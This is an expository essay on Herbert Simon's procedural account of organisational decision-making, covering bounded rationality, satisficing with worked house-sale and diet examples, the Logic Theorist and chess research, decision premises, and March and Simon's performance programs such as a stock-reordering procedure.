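# Decisions as programs: Herbert Simon's procedural account of how organisations decide

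## What Simon objected to in the theory of rational choice

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who studied how people make decisions, especially in organisations such as firms and city governments. He turned his doctoral thesis in political science at the University of Chicago into a book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He later moved into psychology and computing at Carnegie Mellon University, and he won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1978.

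Most of Simon's work on how organisations decide rests on the idea that a decision is a process with steps. Someone notices a problem, searches for possible responses, tests the ones they find, and at some point stops searching. Simon came to treat this sequence as a program, much like one a computer runs. In an organisation, many people each carry out part of it. An observer can try to write the program down, and Simon thought we should judge a decision by the quality of its program as well as by its result. Economists had a quite different account of rational choice, and he developed his own largely by arguing with theirs.

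### The classical model

The rational person of economics is a maximiser who, as Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, put it, "will settle for nothing less than the best". The theory takes one line to write. Let A be the set of things a person could do, p(x | a) the probability that consequence x follows from doing a, and u(x) the value of x to that person on a single scale, which economists call utility. The rational choice is whichever a in A has the highest expected utility:

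EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x), summing over every possible consequence x.

The formula gives an answer only to someone who can fill in all the terms. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, listed what that takes:

1. The chooser knows all the alternatives (the whole of A).
2. The chooser knows the consequences of each alternative, or can compute them.
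3. The chooser is certain how he or she values those consequences, both now and later, when they arrive.
4. The chooser can compare all consequences, however unlike, on one consistent measure of utility.

Anyone who accepts these four demands can predict behaviour without observing it, because the chooser's goals and environment determine the best action and a rational chooser takes it. Simon called this theory strikingly simple and beautiful. But he thought that people come close to meeting its demands only in very simple situations, and that most business and government decisions are far from simple.

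He did not conclude that people are irrational. In the everyday sense of having reasons for what one does, he held, almost all human behaviour has a large rational component. The economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising utility, so that much of what Simon counted as limited but real rationality was irrationality in Becker's vocabulary. Some of the quarrel is therefore about words. The rest is about whether one can explain or improve choices while ignoring how people reach them. (Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of the classical model, thought one could, provided the predictions came out well enough.)

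### Two managers and a playground

Simon traced his doubts about the theory to fieldwork he did as a student. In 1934–35 he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. Simon recalled that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own power. Yet they argued continually over how to divide money between physical maintenance and the supervision of children's play.

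His economics textbooks had a solution. Write m for spending on maintenance, s for spending on supervision, and F(m, s) for the recreation that the two produce together, which economists call a production function. With a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which an extra dollar adds the same amount on either side:

∂F/∂m = ∂F/∂s.

If a dollar adds more in supervision than in the other use, the city should keep moving money to supervision until a dollar adds the same in both. Two managers with the same aim should have been able to work this out together.

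Simon's explanation was that they couldn't, because nobody had a measurable F. Each manager had a rough notion of one, and the two notions were incompatible. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a physical facility, a patch of green in a grey and crowded city. The recreation administrator thought of it as a social facility, where children played together with adults to help and guide them. So the second and fourth demands were not met. The managers could not say what another dollar would produce, and they had no common scale for comparing a well-kept lawn with a well-run game.

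When people cannot connect an organisation's broad goal to particular actions, they judge those actions against a smaller goal that they can connect to them. Organisation theorists call this subgoal identification. The broad goal does not determine which smaller goal people pick. Simon thought the choice depended on their knowledge, their experience and their position in the organisation, and he allowed that self-interest and the drive for power could influence it too.

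Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, reads the episode somewhat differently. He reports that Simon wrote up Milwaukee as a paper for an undergraduate class, and that Simon's revelation was that people's values determine what the facts mean to them. The two readings are compatible but point to different remedies. A good survey of playground use would have helped if the managers only lacked numbers, but if their values decided which numbers mattered, they would first have had to agree on what to survey. Spender's reading seems to me to fit better, because the two managers disagreed about what a playground was, though Simon's lecture also mentions their incompatible notions.

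Milwaukee is only one case, and Simon retold it more than forty years later, when he had a finished theory to illustrate. A study he published with DeWitt Dearborn in 1958 gives firmer support. It used data on how business executives read a casebook description of a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Nobody's budget depended on the answer, so habit of mind is a better explanation than self-interest.

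Simon also finished the theory later than the Milwaukee story might suggest. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, points out that Simon's 1947 book still told administrators to choose the alternative with the largest result for given resources, which is maximisation. Simon did list limits on what people know, but more to qualify the classical theory than to replace it. *Empiricism in Herbert Simon*, a study of the same book, also dates his real break with the classical theory to the 1950s, and finds that his insistence on observation stayed constant throughout his career. Barros connects the break with computers. Simon became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, in 1952, and his 1955 paper on rational choice considered limits on computation as well as limits on knowledge.

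### Bounded, substantive and procedural rationality

The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in print in Simon's *Models of Man* (1957). The principle behind it was that the problems people would have to solve to act with full rationality in the real world are far bigger than those a human mind can handle. *Bounded Rationality in Social Science* (Simon, 2000) sets out a more detailed definition, in which people's choices depend on their goals and the outside world, as in the classical model, but also on what they know, what they can recall when it matters, what courses of action they can think up and how far they can work out the consequences. Simon calls rationality bounded because all these abilities are severely limited.

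In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. Only the goals in this definition belong to the chooser, and the rest concerns the environment, so two people with the same goals in the same situation have the same rational choice, however differently they think. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so judging whether it is requires looking at how the person deliberated.

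Simon's example of the first kind was the cheapest adequate diet. Suppose food j costs c_j per unit and contains a_ij of nutrient i, and a person needs at least b_i of that nutrient. The problem is to choose quantities x_j, none of them negative, that

minimise Σ c_j · x_j subject to Σ a_ij · x_j ≥ b_i for every nutrient i,

with an upper limit on calories as well. This is a linear program, and standard methods solve it. Given the prices and the requirements, Simon wrote, there is only one substantively rational solution. The procedural question is how anybody finds it.

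The history of this problem shows how different the two questions are. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that the economist George Stigler took it up during the Second World War. Knowing of no technique for solving it, he invented a heuristic (a rule of thumb for finding good answers) and reached a diet costing $39.93 a year. In 1947 George Dantzig's new simplex method made an exact solution possible. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on 9 equations in 77 unknowns and arrived at $39.69. Stigler's answer was wrong by the substantive standard, because it cost 24 cents more than the optimum. But it is hard to fault him by the procedural standard, since he came within one per cent of the optimum without a method for finding it.

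Dantzig later tried the method on himself. He wanted to lose weight, so he used a computer to find the diet that would make him feel fullest on under 1,500 calories a day. The solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, because the data listed vinegar as containing no water and the formula measured fullness by the weight of food minus its water. The computer had correctly solved the problem as he had stated it. The "one right answer" is always the answer to a particular formulation of a problem, and the definition of substantive rationality leaves open where that formulation comes from.

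Simon's example of the second kind of case was the travelling salesman, who must visit each of n cities once and return home by the shortest route. A shortest route exists because the number of possible routes is finite, but that number is (n − 1)!/2, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Simon concluded that computing the optimum was infeasible for problems of any substantial size, on computers "present and prospective". He argued that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

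His forecast was too pessimistic. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports that William Cook and colleagues found a route through all the bars and proved that no other order would save even a second. Their method avoids checking every route individually by allowing fractional routes, such as half along one road and half along another. This turns the problem into a linear program whose solution can be no longer than the true shortest route. They then add constraints, splitting the problem into cases when necessary, until this lower limit equals the length of the best route they have found.

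The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that within an hour a heuristic found a route about 0.09 per cent too long, and by the next day it had found the route that turned out to be optimal. Proving that route optimal took about two more months, and the whole project used very roughly 44 years of processor time. A company whose vans leave in the morning should use the first route. For the 1,904,711 places in Waterloo's *World TSP*, nobody yet knows the shortest tour, although the best one found so far is at most about 0.047 per cent too long.

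Far more problems have a computable best answer now than in 1976, in large part because procedures have improved. This supports Simon's general argument, although it overturns his example. Organisations also face a harder obstacle than the salesman, who has a table of distances and a clear goal and lacks only computing time. The Milwaukee managers had no equivalent table, so a faster computer would have had no data to work with.

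People depart from the best choice even when the calculation is easy. Simon described experiments in which subjects predicted the next symbol in a random sequence, 70 per cent one symbol and 30 per cent the other, with a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing the common symbol is right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody did that. Subjects looked for a pattern and ended up guessing each symbol about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Looking for patterns is sensible in most of life but fails on a random sequence. To predict those guesses, an experimenter had to know the subjects' procedure as well as their goal and environment.

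### Why "procedural" is the better name

Barros thinks "bounded rationality", though it became the famous phrase, is less informative than "procedural rationality". To define bounded rationality, one first defines full rationality and then denies that people can exercise it. Any model that drops full rationality therefore qualifies, and Barros suggests this partly explains the phrase's success, since economists with quite different programmes could all adopt it. A procedural account requires more detail. From the 1950s on, Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote a computer program that reproduced their steps and served as the explanation. The program would not run until its author had specified what information the person had, how the person searched, and what ended the search (in Simon's account, finding an alternative that was good enough).

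Simon partly agreed. In his autobiography he conceded that the case for bounded rationality, at least as economists had met it, was largely negative, and that the procedural idea let him set out a positive theory. In 2000 he admitted it was hard to say what empirical predictions follow from bounded rationality. But he never gave up the phrase "bounded rationality", and he used it throughout his Nobel lecture, two years after introducing "procedural rationality". Barros grants that, to a first approximation, the two are views of the same thing, but settles on using "bounded" for the criticism of rational choice theory and "procedural" for the positive account. That seems right, and for organisations the positive account matters more. Knowing that the Milwaukee managers had limited minds does not help us predict next year's playground budget, but a good description of how they argued, what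 they looked up and when they gave in might.

Simon's rivals doubt that decisions need to be described as programs, or that such a description would be true. Economists who defend optimisation treat the decision as the best choice available, whatever steps led to it. The garbage can model explains choices by which problems and solutions happen to be present at the same time. Some students of organisational practice hold that people act first and name the decision afterwards. These rivals disagree with Simon, and with each other, about whether anyone can recover a decision program and test it, whether better procedures bring better results, and where a decision is made when many people and machines contribute to it.

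## Simon's view of one decision: search until an alternative is good enough

Simon first wrote his positive theory as mathematics, for one person making one choice, and only later as computer programs. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he based the mathematical version on everyday familiarity with how people choose, which he called casual empiricism, and left testing it for later.

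### The parts of the model

Simon's chooser faces the following:

- A, the set of all the alternatives, as in the classical model.
- Å, the alternatives the chooser actually considers, which may be a small part of A.
- S, the set of possible outcomes.
- S_a, the outcomes that could follow from alternative a, as far as the chooser knows.
- V(s), the pay-off, which is the utility of outcome s to the chooser.

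Most of this is ordinary decision theory, but Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the distinction between A and Å with inspiring later economic work on "limited consideration", for example on consumers who never notice some of the products on sale.

The classical maximiser weighs these pay-offs by their probabilities. A more cautious chooser can ignore the probabilities and take the alternative whose worst outcome is the least bad. Both have to value every outcome of every alternative before choosing. Simon wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind.

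His main simplification was to let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house might count any price from $15,000 upwards as satisfactory. Psychologists call that boundary the aspiration level. The choice then goes like this:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory, so that V(s) = 1 for every s in S′.
2. Look among the considered alternatives for an a whose possible outcomes all lie in S′ (in symbols, S_a ⊆ S′).
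3. Take the first one that turns up, and stop.
4. If satisfactory alternatives are easy to find, raise the aspiration level for next time. If none turns up, lower it and search again.

Simon soon called this satisficing. The first two steps are the core of the model. He added the others because the core alone guarantees neither that a satisfactory alternative exists nor that there is only one.

An alternative fails the second step if any of its possible outcomes lies outside S′, even if it would probably turn out well. It may pass once the chooser learns more. At the start, the chooser may know so little that any outcome could follow from a, so S_a is the whole of S. Each thing the chooser learns makes S_a smaller. The chooser saves effort by gathering this information only about alternatives that look likely to lead into S′. Once an alternative passes, more information cannot improve the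 choice, because 1 is the highest possible score.

Simon compared this with a distinction from linear programming, the method behind the cheapest-diet problem. Checking that a plan is feasible means checking that it satisfies a list of inequalities, while optimising means finding the best of all the feasible plans. A satisficer turns the goal into one more inequality. Instead of minimising the cost of the diet, the shopper adds

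Σ c_j · x_j ≤ 40

to the nutritional requirements and buys any diet that passes. Stigler's diet at $39.93 passes, and so does the true optimum at $39.69, and the shopper has no reason to care which. How much work this saves depends on the ceiling. At $39.69 only an optimal diet passes, so the shopper is back to solving the original problem, and at $39 nothing passes at all. Simon said the method would do for practical purposes provided the chooser could set the minimum "reasonably", and a lot hangs on that word.

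He also considered the objection that if $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices for the house, a rational seller surely prefers $25,000. He replied that a two-valued V can be a fair approximation when extra money quickly loses its value to the seller, but that is a claim about the seller's tastes, and many sellers would dispute it. His better reply is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next, so the seller never chooses between the two prices.

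### Several goals at once

Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige, and have no common unit for them. In place of a single pay-off, Simon used a list (V₁, …, V_n) with a minimum standard k_i for each item. An outcome is satisfactory if

V_i(s) ≥ k_i for every i.

The same formula covers a group, with V_i as the pay-off to its i-th member. The two managers who quarrelled over Milwaukee's playgrounds could have used it. Any budget that kept the upkeep of the grounds above one manager's minimum and the supervision of play above the other's would have satisfied both, and neither would have had to say how much upkeep a given amount of supervision is worth. If the city could not afford both minimums, one manager would still have had to give way.

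Without a common scale, strength on one count cannot make up for weakness on another. A person following the rule would turn down a job with an excellent salary and a climate just below standard, but accept one that is barely adequate in every respect. People do, at least sometimes, trade a weakness on one count for a strength on another, so the rule probably fits early screening of options better than a final choice between two.

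### Selling a house

Suppose a seller starts with an aspiration level of $80,000 and lowers it by $3,000 for each day the house stays unsold. One offer arrives each day and lapses if the seller refuses it.

| Day | Aspiration level | Offer | Seller's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 68 | Refuses |
| 2 | 77 | 74 | Refuses |
| 3 | 74 | 71 | Refuses |
| 4 | 71 | 79 | Accepts |

On each day S′ is the set of prices at or above that day's level, so the seller only has to compare the offer with that level. The seller never estimates the chance of a better offer, and stops on day four even though a buyer might have offered 85 on day five. The seller refused 74 on day two but would have accepted it on day four, because the level had fallen. The rule stayed the same throughout, though the seller might look inconsistent to someone who saw only the offers and the answers.

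The order of the offers matters as much as their size. If the same four had arrived in the order 79, 74, 71 and 68, the seller would have refused them all, including the best, which would have been 1 too low on the first day.

The seller in Simon's appendix behaves in much the same way. This seller assumes a price at which the house is certain to go by some final day, starts "quite high", watches the offers, and adjusts the acceptance price up or down until a buyer meets it. Simon called this a "bumbling kind of rationality" and thought it good enough for a wide range of practical purposes. (A seller who knew the probability of every future offer could calculate the best price to hold out for each day.)

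Instead of lowering the standard after a run of bad offers, the seller could advertise in the next town, which widens Å. Simon described a chooser who tends to widen the search as more persistent. He had noticed this tendency when he gave students and friends a hot-dog-stand problem devised by the economist Franco Modigliani. One option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability nobody could compute. His subjects were extremely reluctant to keep to the options in the problem and tried to invent safer ones.

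### A program as a theory

Nobody could carry out Simon's 1955 procedure exactly as written, because it doesn't specify which alternative to look at first. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and two RAND researchers, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, argued for using programs as explanations, which must specify such details. These programs consist of elementary operations on symbols and definite rules for combining them, so anyone can work out exactly what behaviour will follow.

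They wrote that a program describes a person's behaviour in the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and they insisted that this was not a comparison of brains with computers. An engineer works out what the equation implies, compares the result with the circuit and corrects the equation where the two disagree. A psychologist can do the same with a program, using a computer to work out what it implies because it is usually too long to follow by hand. A theory of this kind has to generate the steps a person takes as well as the answer, so it can be wrong about the steps even when it gets the answer right.

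Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searches for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. It usually works backwards from the target, the statement it has to prove, and tries its methods in a fixed order. In substitution, it looks for a known theorem that it can turn into the target by replacing variables. In detachment, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and then tries to prove A. In chaining, it looks for an intermediate statement that links the two sides of an implication.

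When the experimenters gave the program "p implies p" to prove, it found no theorem suitable for substitution. Detachment led it to a new problem, proving p, which is hopeless because p can stand for any statement, true or false. Chaining then led it to the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom. The program can print out these steps, including the dead ends, and a researcher can compare the printout with a transcript of a person thinking aloud over the same problem.

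Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic work on logic, and it proved 38 of them, about half of those in under a minute each. Its failures are better evidence of how it worked. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the experimenters erased them, it could not prove 2.12, but when they restored one as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People, too, find a problem easier after solving the ones that lead up to it, and a hint can help them solve a problem they had failed to solve.

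The three authors thought the program's ability to solve such problems at all was strong evidence for their theory. The only other fully specified method was to try every possibility, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years on theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. But a program that solves a problem shows only one way to solve it, and a person may use another. The authors acknowledged this, and said they had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to records of people at work. So far they could compare only broad qualities, such as the effect of hints. The stricter test of comparing the program step by step with a particular person came later, as did simulations of real managers.

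Simon thought economists could use such evidence as well. In his Nobel lecture he discussed a suggestion he attributed to Friedman, that researchers cannot directly test the assumption that people behave rationally, only the predictions that follow from it. Simon replied that this would be true if there were no microscopes, but that researchers can observe people making decisions second by second.

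The Logic Theorist is a simple satisficer. A proof is either valid or invalid, so its pay-off takes only the values 1 and 0, and the program stops at the first valid proof it finds even if a shorter one exists. It has no aspiration level that it could lower to accept a partial proof, so it gives up when the search goes on too long.

### Chess

Chess is a harder test. Every position is in principle won, drawn or lost for White, so a best move always exists, like the travelling salesman's shortest route. But a player has to choose a move when there are far more continuations than anyone could examine. *The game of chess*, a later handbook chapter, therefore treats the choice of moves as a matter of procedural rationality.

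In 1955 Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, with roughly thirty choices at every move. He then applied his own procedure to two middle-game positions. White picks some clearly won positions as S′, finds a move that seems to lead to one of them, and checks Black's replies. If a reply spoils the win, White tries another move. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each position.

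That evidence came from one man trying his own method on two positions. Adriaan de Groot, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, supplied better evidence by studying how chess players think, and Simon's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon continued the work. According to Simon's 1976 summary of the results, expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. They remember many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them. They also form an aspiration for the position, revise it as they go, and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

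Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for the patterns themselves. They had three players, ranging from novice to master, copy a position that stayed in view and rebuild a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds. They used glances back at the board in the copying task, and long pauses in the memory task, to mark the boundaries between patterns. Three players are too few to say much about chess players in general, but the method allowed researchers to study remembered patterns through players' behaviour.

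Patterns also help with the order of search, which the 1955 model had left open. A master who recognises a pattern remembers the moves that go with it and can look at those first. De Groot found that world-class players did not examine many more moves than weaker experts, but they reached the promising ones much sooner. He judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

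The small number of continuations does not by itself show that chess players satisfice. A player who looked at 80 continuations and played the best of them would also stay under 100, but would be maximising over a small Å. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the player stopped. Simon's example of a player who finds a forced checkmate and plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate does not distinguish them, because nothing beats a forced mate and a maximiser would stop there too. The finding that players revise their aspirations during the search is more useful, because someone who picks the best of a fixed set of moves doesn't need an aspiration level.

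### Where the standard and the order of search come from

Simon described how an aspiration level moves but said little about where it starts. He mentioned the economist's answer, which is the price at which the seller would be equally happy to sell or to keep the house, but a seller has to work that price out somehow. The starting level can decide the result. Suppose the same four offers arrive in their original order and the seller again comes down by 3 a day:

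| Starting level | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 68 or less | Sells on day one for 68 |
| Above 68, up to 77 | Sells on day two for 74 |
| Above 77, up to 88 | Sells on day four for 79 |
| Above 88 | Still unsold after day four |

An outsider who learns that the house went for 79 on day four therefore cannot tell whether the seller's aspiration level began at 78 or at 88. An outsider who chooses the aspiration level after seeing the sale can make almost any sale look like satisficing. Giarlotta and Petralia report that there is still no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change. They also suggest that economists may have been slow to take up Simon's idea partly because "satisficing" depends so much on context that it is unclear what would refute it. A researcher could address this by asking the seller for the level before the offers arrive, or by having the seller think aloud.

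*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) formalises a slightly fuzzy standard, but this does not fill the gap, because its theorem takes the threshold x₀ as given. The satisficer's values need only stay within a tolerance ε of a sharp step from 0 to 1 at x₀. Li, Wang and Zhou proved, using the proof-checking language Lean 4, that only one threshold can fit if ε is below ½, since between two rival thresholds the value would have to lie within ε of both 0 and 1. A tolerance that small also excludes any standard that shades continuously from unacceptable to acceptable, because the value passes through ½ on the way. In their own example, a shopper's approval climbs steadily from 0.05 to 0.95 as quality rises from 6 to 7, which breaks the condition because approval is ½ at 6.5.

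The larger gap in Simon's account is the order of search, which matters because the first satisfactory alternative is chosen. A house seller considers offers in the order buyers make them, but a manager choosing a supplier decides whom to call first. Calling the same suppliers in a different order can lead to a different contract, even if the manager's standard stays the same. Simon wrote in 1955 that for choices like this "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

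The 1958 programs specify an order of search, but only case by case. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that a program describes one person in one class of situations and must be changed when either changes. They expected people with similar training to have similar programs, and granted that without such similarities there could be no general theory of problem solving. Chess supports this expectation to some extent, since experts learn many of the same patterns through study and practice. It is less clear why two house sellers would have the same search habits. In a firm, though, a manager may set the minimum price, and an employee may work from a list that says which buyers to call first and how long to wait before lowering the price.

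## Simon's view of the organisation: programs and decision premises

Simon held that an organisation shapes its members' decisions largely by supplying some of the inputs, which he called decision premises. An employee who sells houses for a firm, for example, can stop at the first good enough offer, as Simon's lone seller did, but other people have set the standard for a good enough offer and the order of search. Simon also held that an organisation keeps ready-made programs for situations that recur.

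### Facts and values

In an edition of *Administrative Behavior* published fifty years after the first, Simon (1997) compared making a decision with manufacturing a product, where specialised departments each make a component and someone assembles them. When a firm considers a new product, different specialists supply premises for the final decision: design engineers suggest ways to improve the product or lower its cost, marketing specialists estimate how many people will buy it, financial specialists work out how to pay for the factory, and lawyers look for possible trouble over patents and liability.

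A factual premise is a claim about the world that can turn out to be false. A value premise is a goal or a standard. In a passage that Spender quotes, Simon called these the "is's" and the "should's", and said that reasoning can begin only after both have been supplied. His example was a city planning a new street. The value premises include convenient travel, safety, the effect on property values and a fair division of the cost among taxpayers. The factual premises include how long each kind of pavement lasts and what each route would cost. The decision depends on how much weight the city gives each objective and how far it expects each plan to achieve that objective.

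The distinction between facts and values matters because the city can test a claim about pavement, but no test will show how much speed is worth giving up for safety. Simon wanted legislators to control policy and leave technical matters to administrators, who know more about them. He admitted that problems do not come already divided into facts and values. A police department treats catching criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting the public, and whether catching them does protect the public is a question of fact.

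Simon also argued that administrators who refuse to weigh their goals against each other end up doing so anyway. If a recreation department spends most of its money on athletics for adolescent boys, it has given that goal a large weight, whatever its head had in mind. Suppose the head had two plans, one scoring 10 for children's health and 4 for enjoyable leisure, and the other scoring 6 and 8. If w_h and w_l are the weights on health and leisure, choosing the first plan implies

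10·w_h + 4·w_l ≥ 6·w_h + 8·w_l, and therefore w_h ≥ w_l.

This inference applies to the head's thinking only if he or she compared the two plans. A satisficer who accepted the first plan because it met a minimum standard for both goals never weighed health against leisure. Simon's argument still holds in that case, because it is about what a decision amounts to in practice, but the weights would be a poor description of how the head decided.

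### How premises reach the person who acts

The people who carry out an organisation's work are usually near the bottom of its hierarchy. In Simon's example of a battle, the machine gunner does the fighting, but the major probably has more effect on the outcome because the major decides where the gunner will stand and what the objective is. The gunner still makes many decisions, but bases them on premises set by the major.

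Simon gave three reasons for taking some decisions away from the people who do the work. One is coordination. If ten people build a boat and each follows a private plan, the boat will probably be less seaworthy than if they all followed the same mediocre plan. Another is expertise. A firm can add a lawyer's knowledge to an engineer's, although it cannot combine one worker's sharp eye with another's steady hand. The third is accountability to a board of directors or a legislature.

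The most obvious way to supply a premise is by authority. Simon took his definition largely from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management. A subordinate accepts authority by following a superior's decision without examining its merits. On this definition authority can also run upwards, since an executive who takes a secretary's recommendation about filing cabinets without reviewing it has accepted the secretary's authority. Authority has limits, and people disobey when it goes beyond what Simon called the zone of acceptance.

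Organisations also influence decisions in ways that depend less on orders. Training gives people facts, approved solutions and habits of thought in advance, so they need less supervision later. Advice and information travel in every direction, though Simon noted that bulletins from headquarters often have no effect on anyone's work. Loyalty leads people to judge options by their consequences for the organisation, or for their own part of it. Organisations also instruct people to be efficient, which means reaching their goals with the fewest resources, whatever those goals are.

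This is why Simon preferred to explain behaviour in organisations by premises rather than roles, the usual explanation in sociology. If a role supplies only some of the premises for a decision, people in the same job can reason from them, add what they know, and reach different decisions, whereas a fixed pattern of behaviour, like an actor's part, would leave them nothing to work out. A researcher who knows only someone's job can therefore predict some of that person's choices but will get others wrong.

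### Who designed the battleship?

Near the end of the book, Simon wrote that almost no decision in an organisation is the work of one person. One person may sign the final order, but its components come from many people, through formal and informal channels. He called this a composite decision. His longest illustration was an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, published in 1923 by Sir Oswyn Murray, its senior civil servant. The work went roughly in this order:

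| Who | What they supplied |
| --- | --- |
| First Sea Lord and Assistant Chief of Naval Staff | The speed, range, offensive power and armour they wanted, in general terms |
| Director of Naval Construction, working with the Controller | Alternative outline schemes, with estimates of size and cost |
| Sea Lords | Agreement on the general lines of the ship |
| Naval constructors | Approximate dimensions and shape |
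| Engineer-in-Chief | Position of the engines, shafts, bunkers and funnels |
| Director of Naval Ordnance | Position of the guns and magazines, and the supply of ammunition |
| Directors of torpedoes and electrical engineering | Torpedo armament, generators and lighting |
| Directors of equipment, signals and navigation | Boats, anchors, wireless and navigating arrangements |
| Round-table conferences | Compromises where the requirements clashed |
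| Board of Admiralty | Final approval |

About fourteen departments took part in settling the details of the ship. The main value premises came from the top, and most of the technical knowledge came from below. But the technical conferences also had to make value judgements. When everyone's requirements would not fit into one hull, they had to agree on the compromises that would least harm the ship, which meant weighing one quality against another. The Director of Naval Construction also had to anticipate some premises before the experts responsible for them were involved, so he had to know enough about gunnery, signalling and the other subjects to guess what those experts would later accept.

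Simon thought the case showed that an organisation can draw on every kind of expertise without its lines of authority getting in the way. A later essay, *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, finds this far too optimistic. It cites the Second World War, when the government's scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann interfered with the physicist Patrick Blackett's efforts to use operational research against submarines. That was a different war and a different kind of work, so it does not show that Murray's account was wrong. Murray's account is more directly open to doubt because he helped to run the department he was describing, and probably described its procedure as it was supposed to work.

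The essay's general complaint is stronger. Simon tended to assume that people would combine many premises into a decision coherently, although he built his theory of the individual on the limits of human reasoning. The Admiralty case is good evidence that many people can contribute to one decision but weak evidence that they usually do so smoothly.

### Performance programs

In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James G. March, a political scientist who worked with him at Carnegie, described how an organisation stores its responses to recurring situations. When an alarm gong sounds in a fire station, or an applicant for relief sits down at a social worker's desk, an elaborate series of actions follows with almost no search or deliberation. March and Simon called such a stored response a performance program. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*,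 used text-mining software on the book and counted the concept "program" 278 times, 257 of them in the last two chapters, on the limits of rationality and on innovation.

It may seem odd to call a fire crew's response a decision. Simon's definition was very broad, and covered any process that narrows the many things a person could physically do to the one thing the person does. He counted a typist's trained reflex in hitting the right key. Some readers think he took too little interest in such reflexes. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior*, an essay on the book's influence, points out that Simon set aside habit and emotion, which had been central for the pragmatist philosophers before the war. A program can certainly be a habit, and many people who follow one could not write it down. (The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later built a theory of the firm on such patterns, under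 the name of routines.)

A program can let actions depend on circumstances. It may include branches, such as one response if a tank is full and another if it is empty, or a calculation whose result depends on the day's figures. March and Simon counted an activity as routine even when it involved some choice, provided people made the choice by a definite calculation.

Programs differ in whether they specify activities or results. An assembly worker may have instructions for each movement, while a sales representative may have only a target. March and Simon expected organisations to specify activities when supervisors can easily watch the work but cannot easily measure its output, and when experts understand better than the workers how activities affect output. In the opposite conditions they expected organisations to specify results, which leaves workers more discretion because they have to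 find the means.

People can also have less discretion than they appear to. A doctor who treats a common infection without consulting anyone may be following a program learned at medical school that is as fixed as any in a clerk's manual. An observer who knows only the hospital's rules would mistake this for free judgement.

### A stock-reordering program from trigger to exception

March and Simon's example of a program was a procedure for keeping a warehouse supplied:

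1. When someone takes material from stock, check whether the amount left is at least as large as the buffer stock, which is the reserve the firm wants to hold.
2. If it is smaller, look up how much the sales department expects to sell in the next k months.
3. Put that figure into the order-quantity formula, and write a purchase order for the result.

Suppose the buffer for a certain part is 60 and k is 3. The warehouse has 75 in stock, and someone takes 20. The 55 that remain are fewer than 60, so the program starts. The sales forecast for the next three months is 300, or 1,200 a year. A common order-quantity formula balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods. If D is yearly sales, K the cost of placing one order, h the cost of storing one part for a year and Q the size of each order, the yearly cost is

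K·D/Q + h·Q/2.

As orders get larger, the first term falls and the second rises. Their total is lowest at Q = √(2KD/h). With K = $25 and h = $1.50, the clerk orders 200 parts.

The clerk has made a composite decision in a few minutes, contributing the arithmetic and a signature. The 55 came from the shelf, the 300 from the sales department, the two costs probably from the accountants, and the buffer, k and the formula from whoever wrote the program.

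Even this short program is incomplete. If another withdrawal comes before the new parts arrive, it will also leave fewer than 60, and a clerk who followed the three steps literally would order another 200. An experienced clerk avoids this by counting the parts already on order. The written program therefore differs slightly from the one people carry out, and automating the written version would soon overstock the warehouse.

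March and Simon contrasted this program with one that makes the clerk responsible for deciding when to reorder and how much, considering the costs of holding stock and of running out, and the savings on bulk orders. The second program specifies a goal and leaves the means open. To act on it rationally, the clerk would have to write down a cost function, estimate the figures in it and derive an ordering rule, which somebody else had already done in writing the first program.

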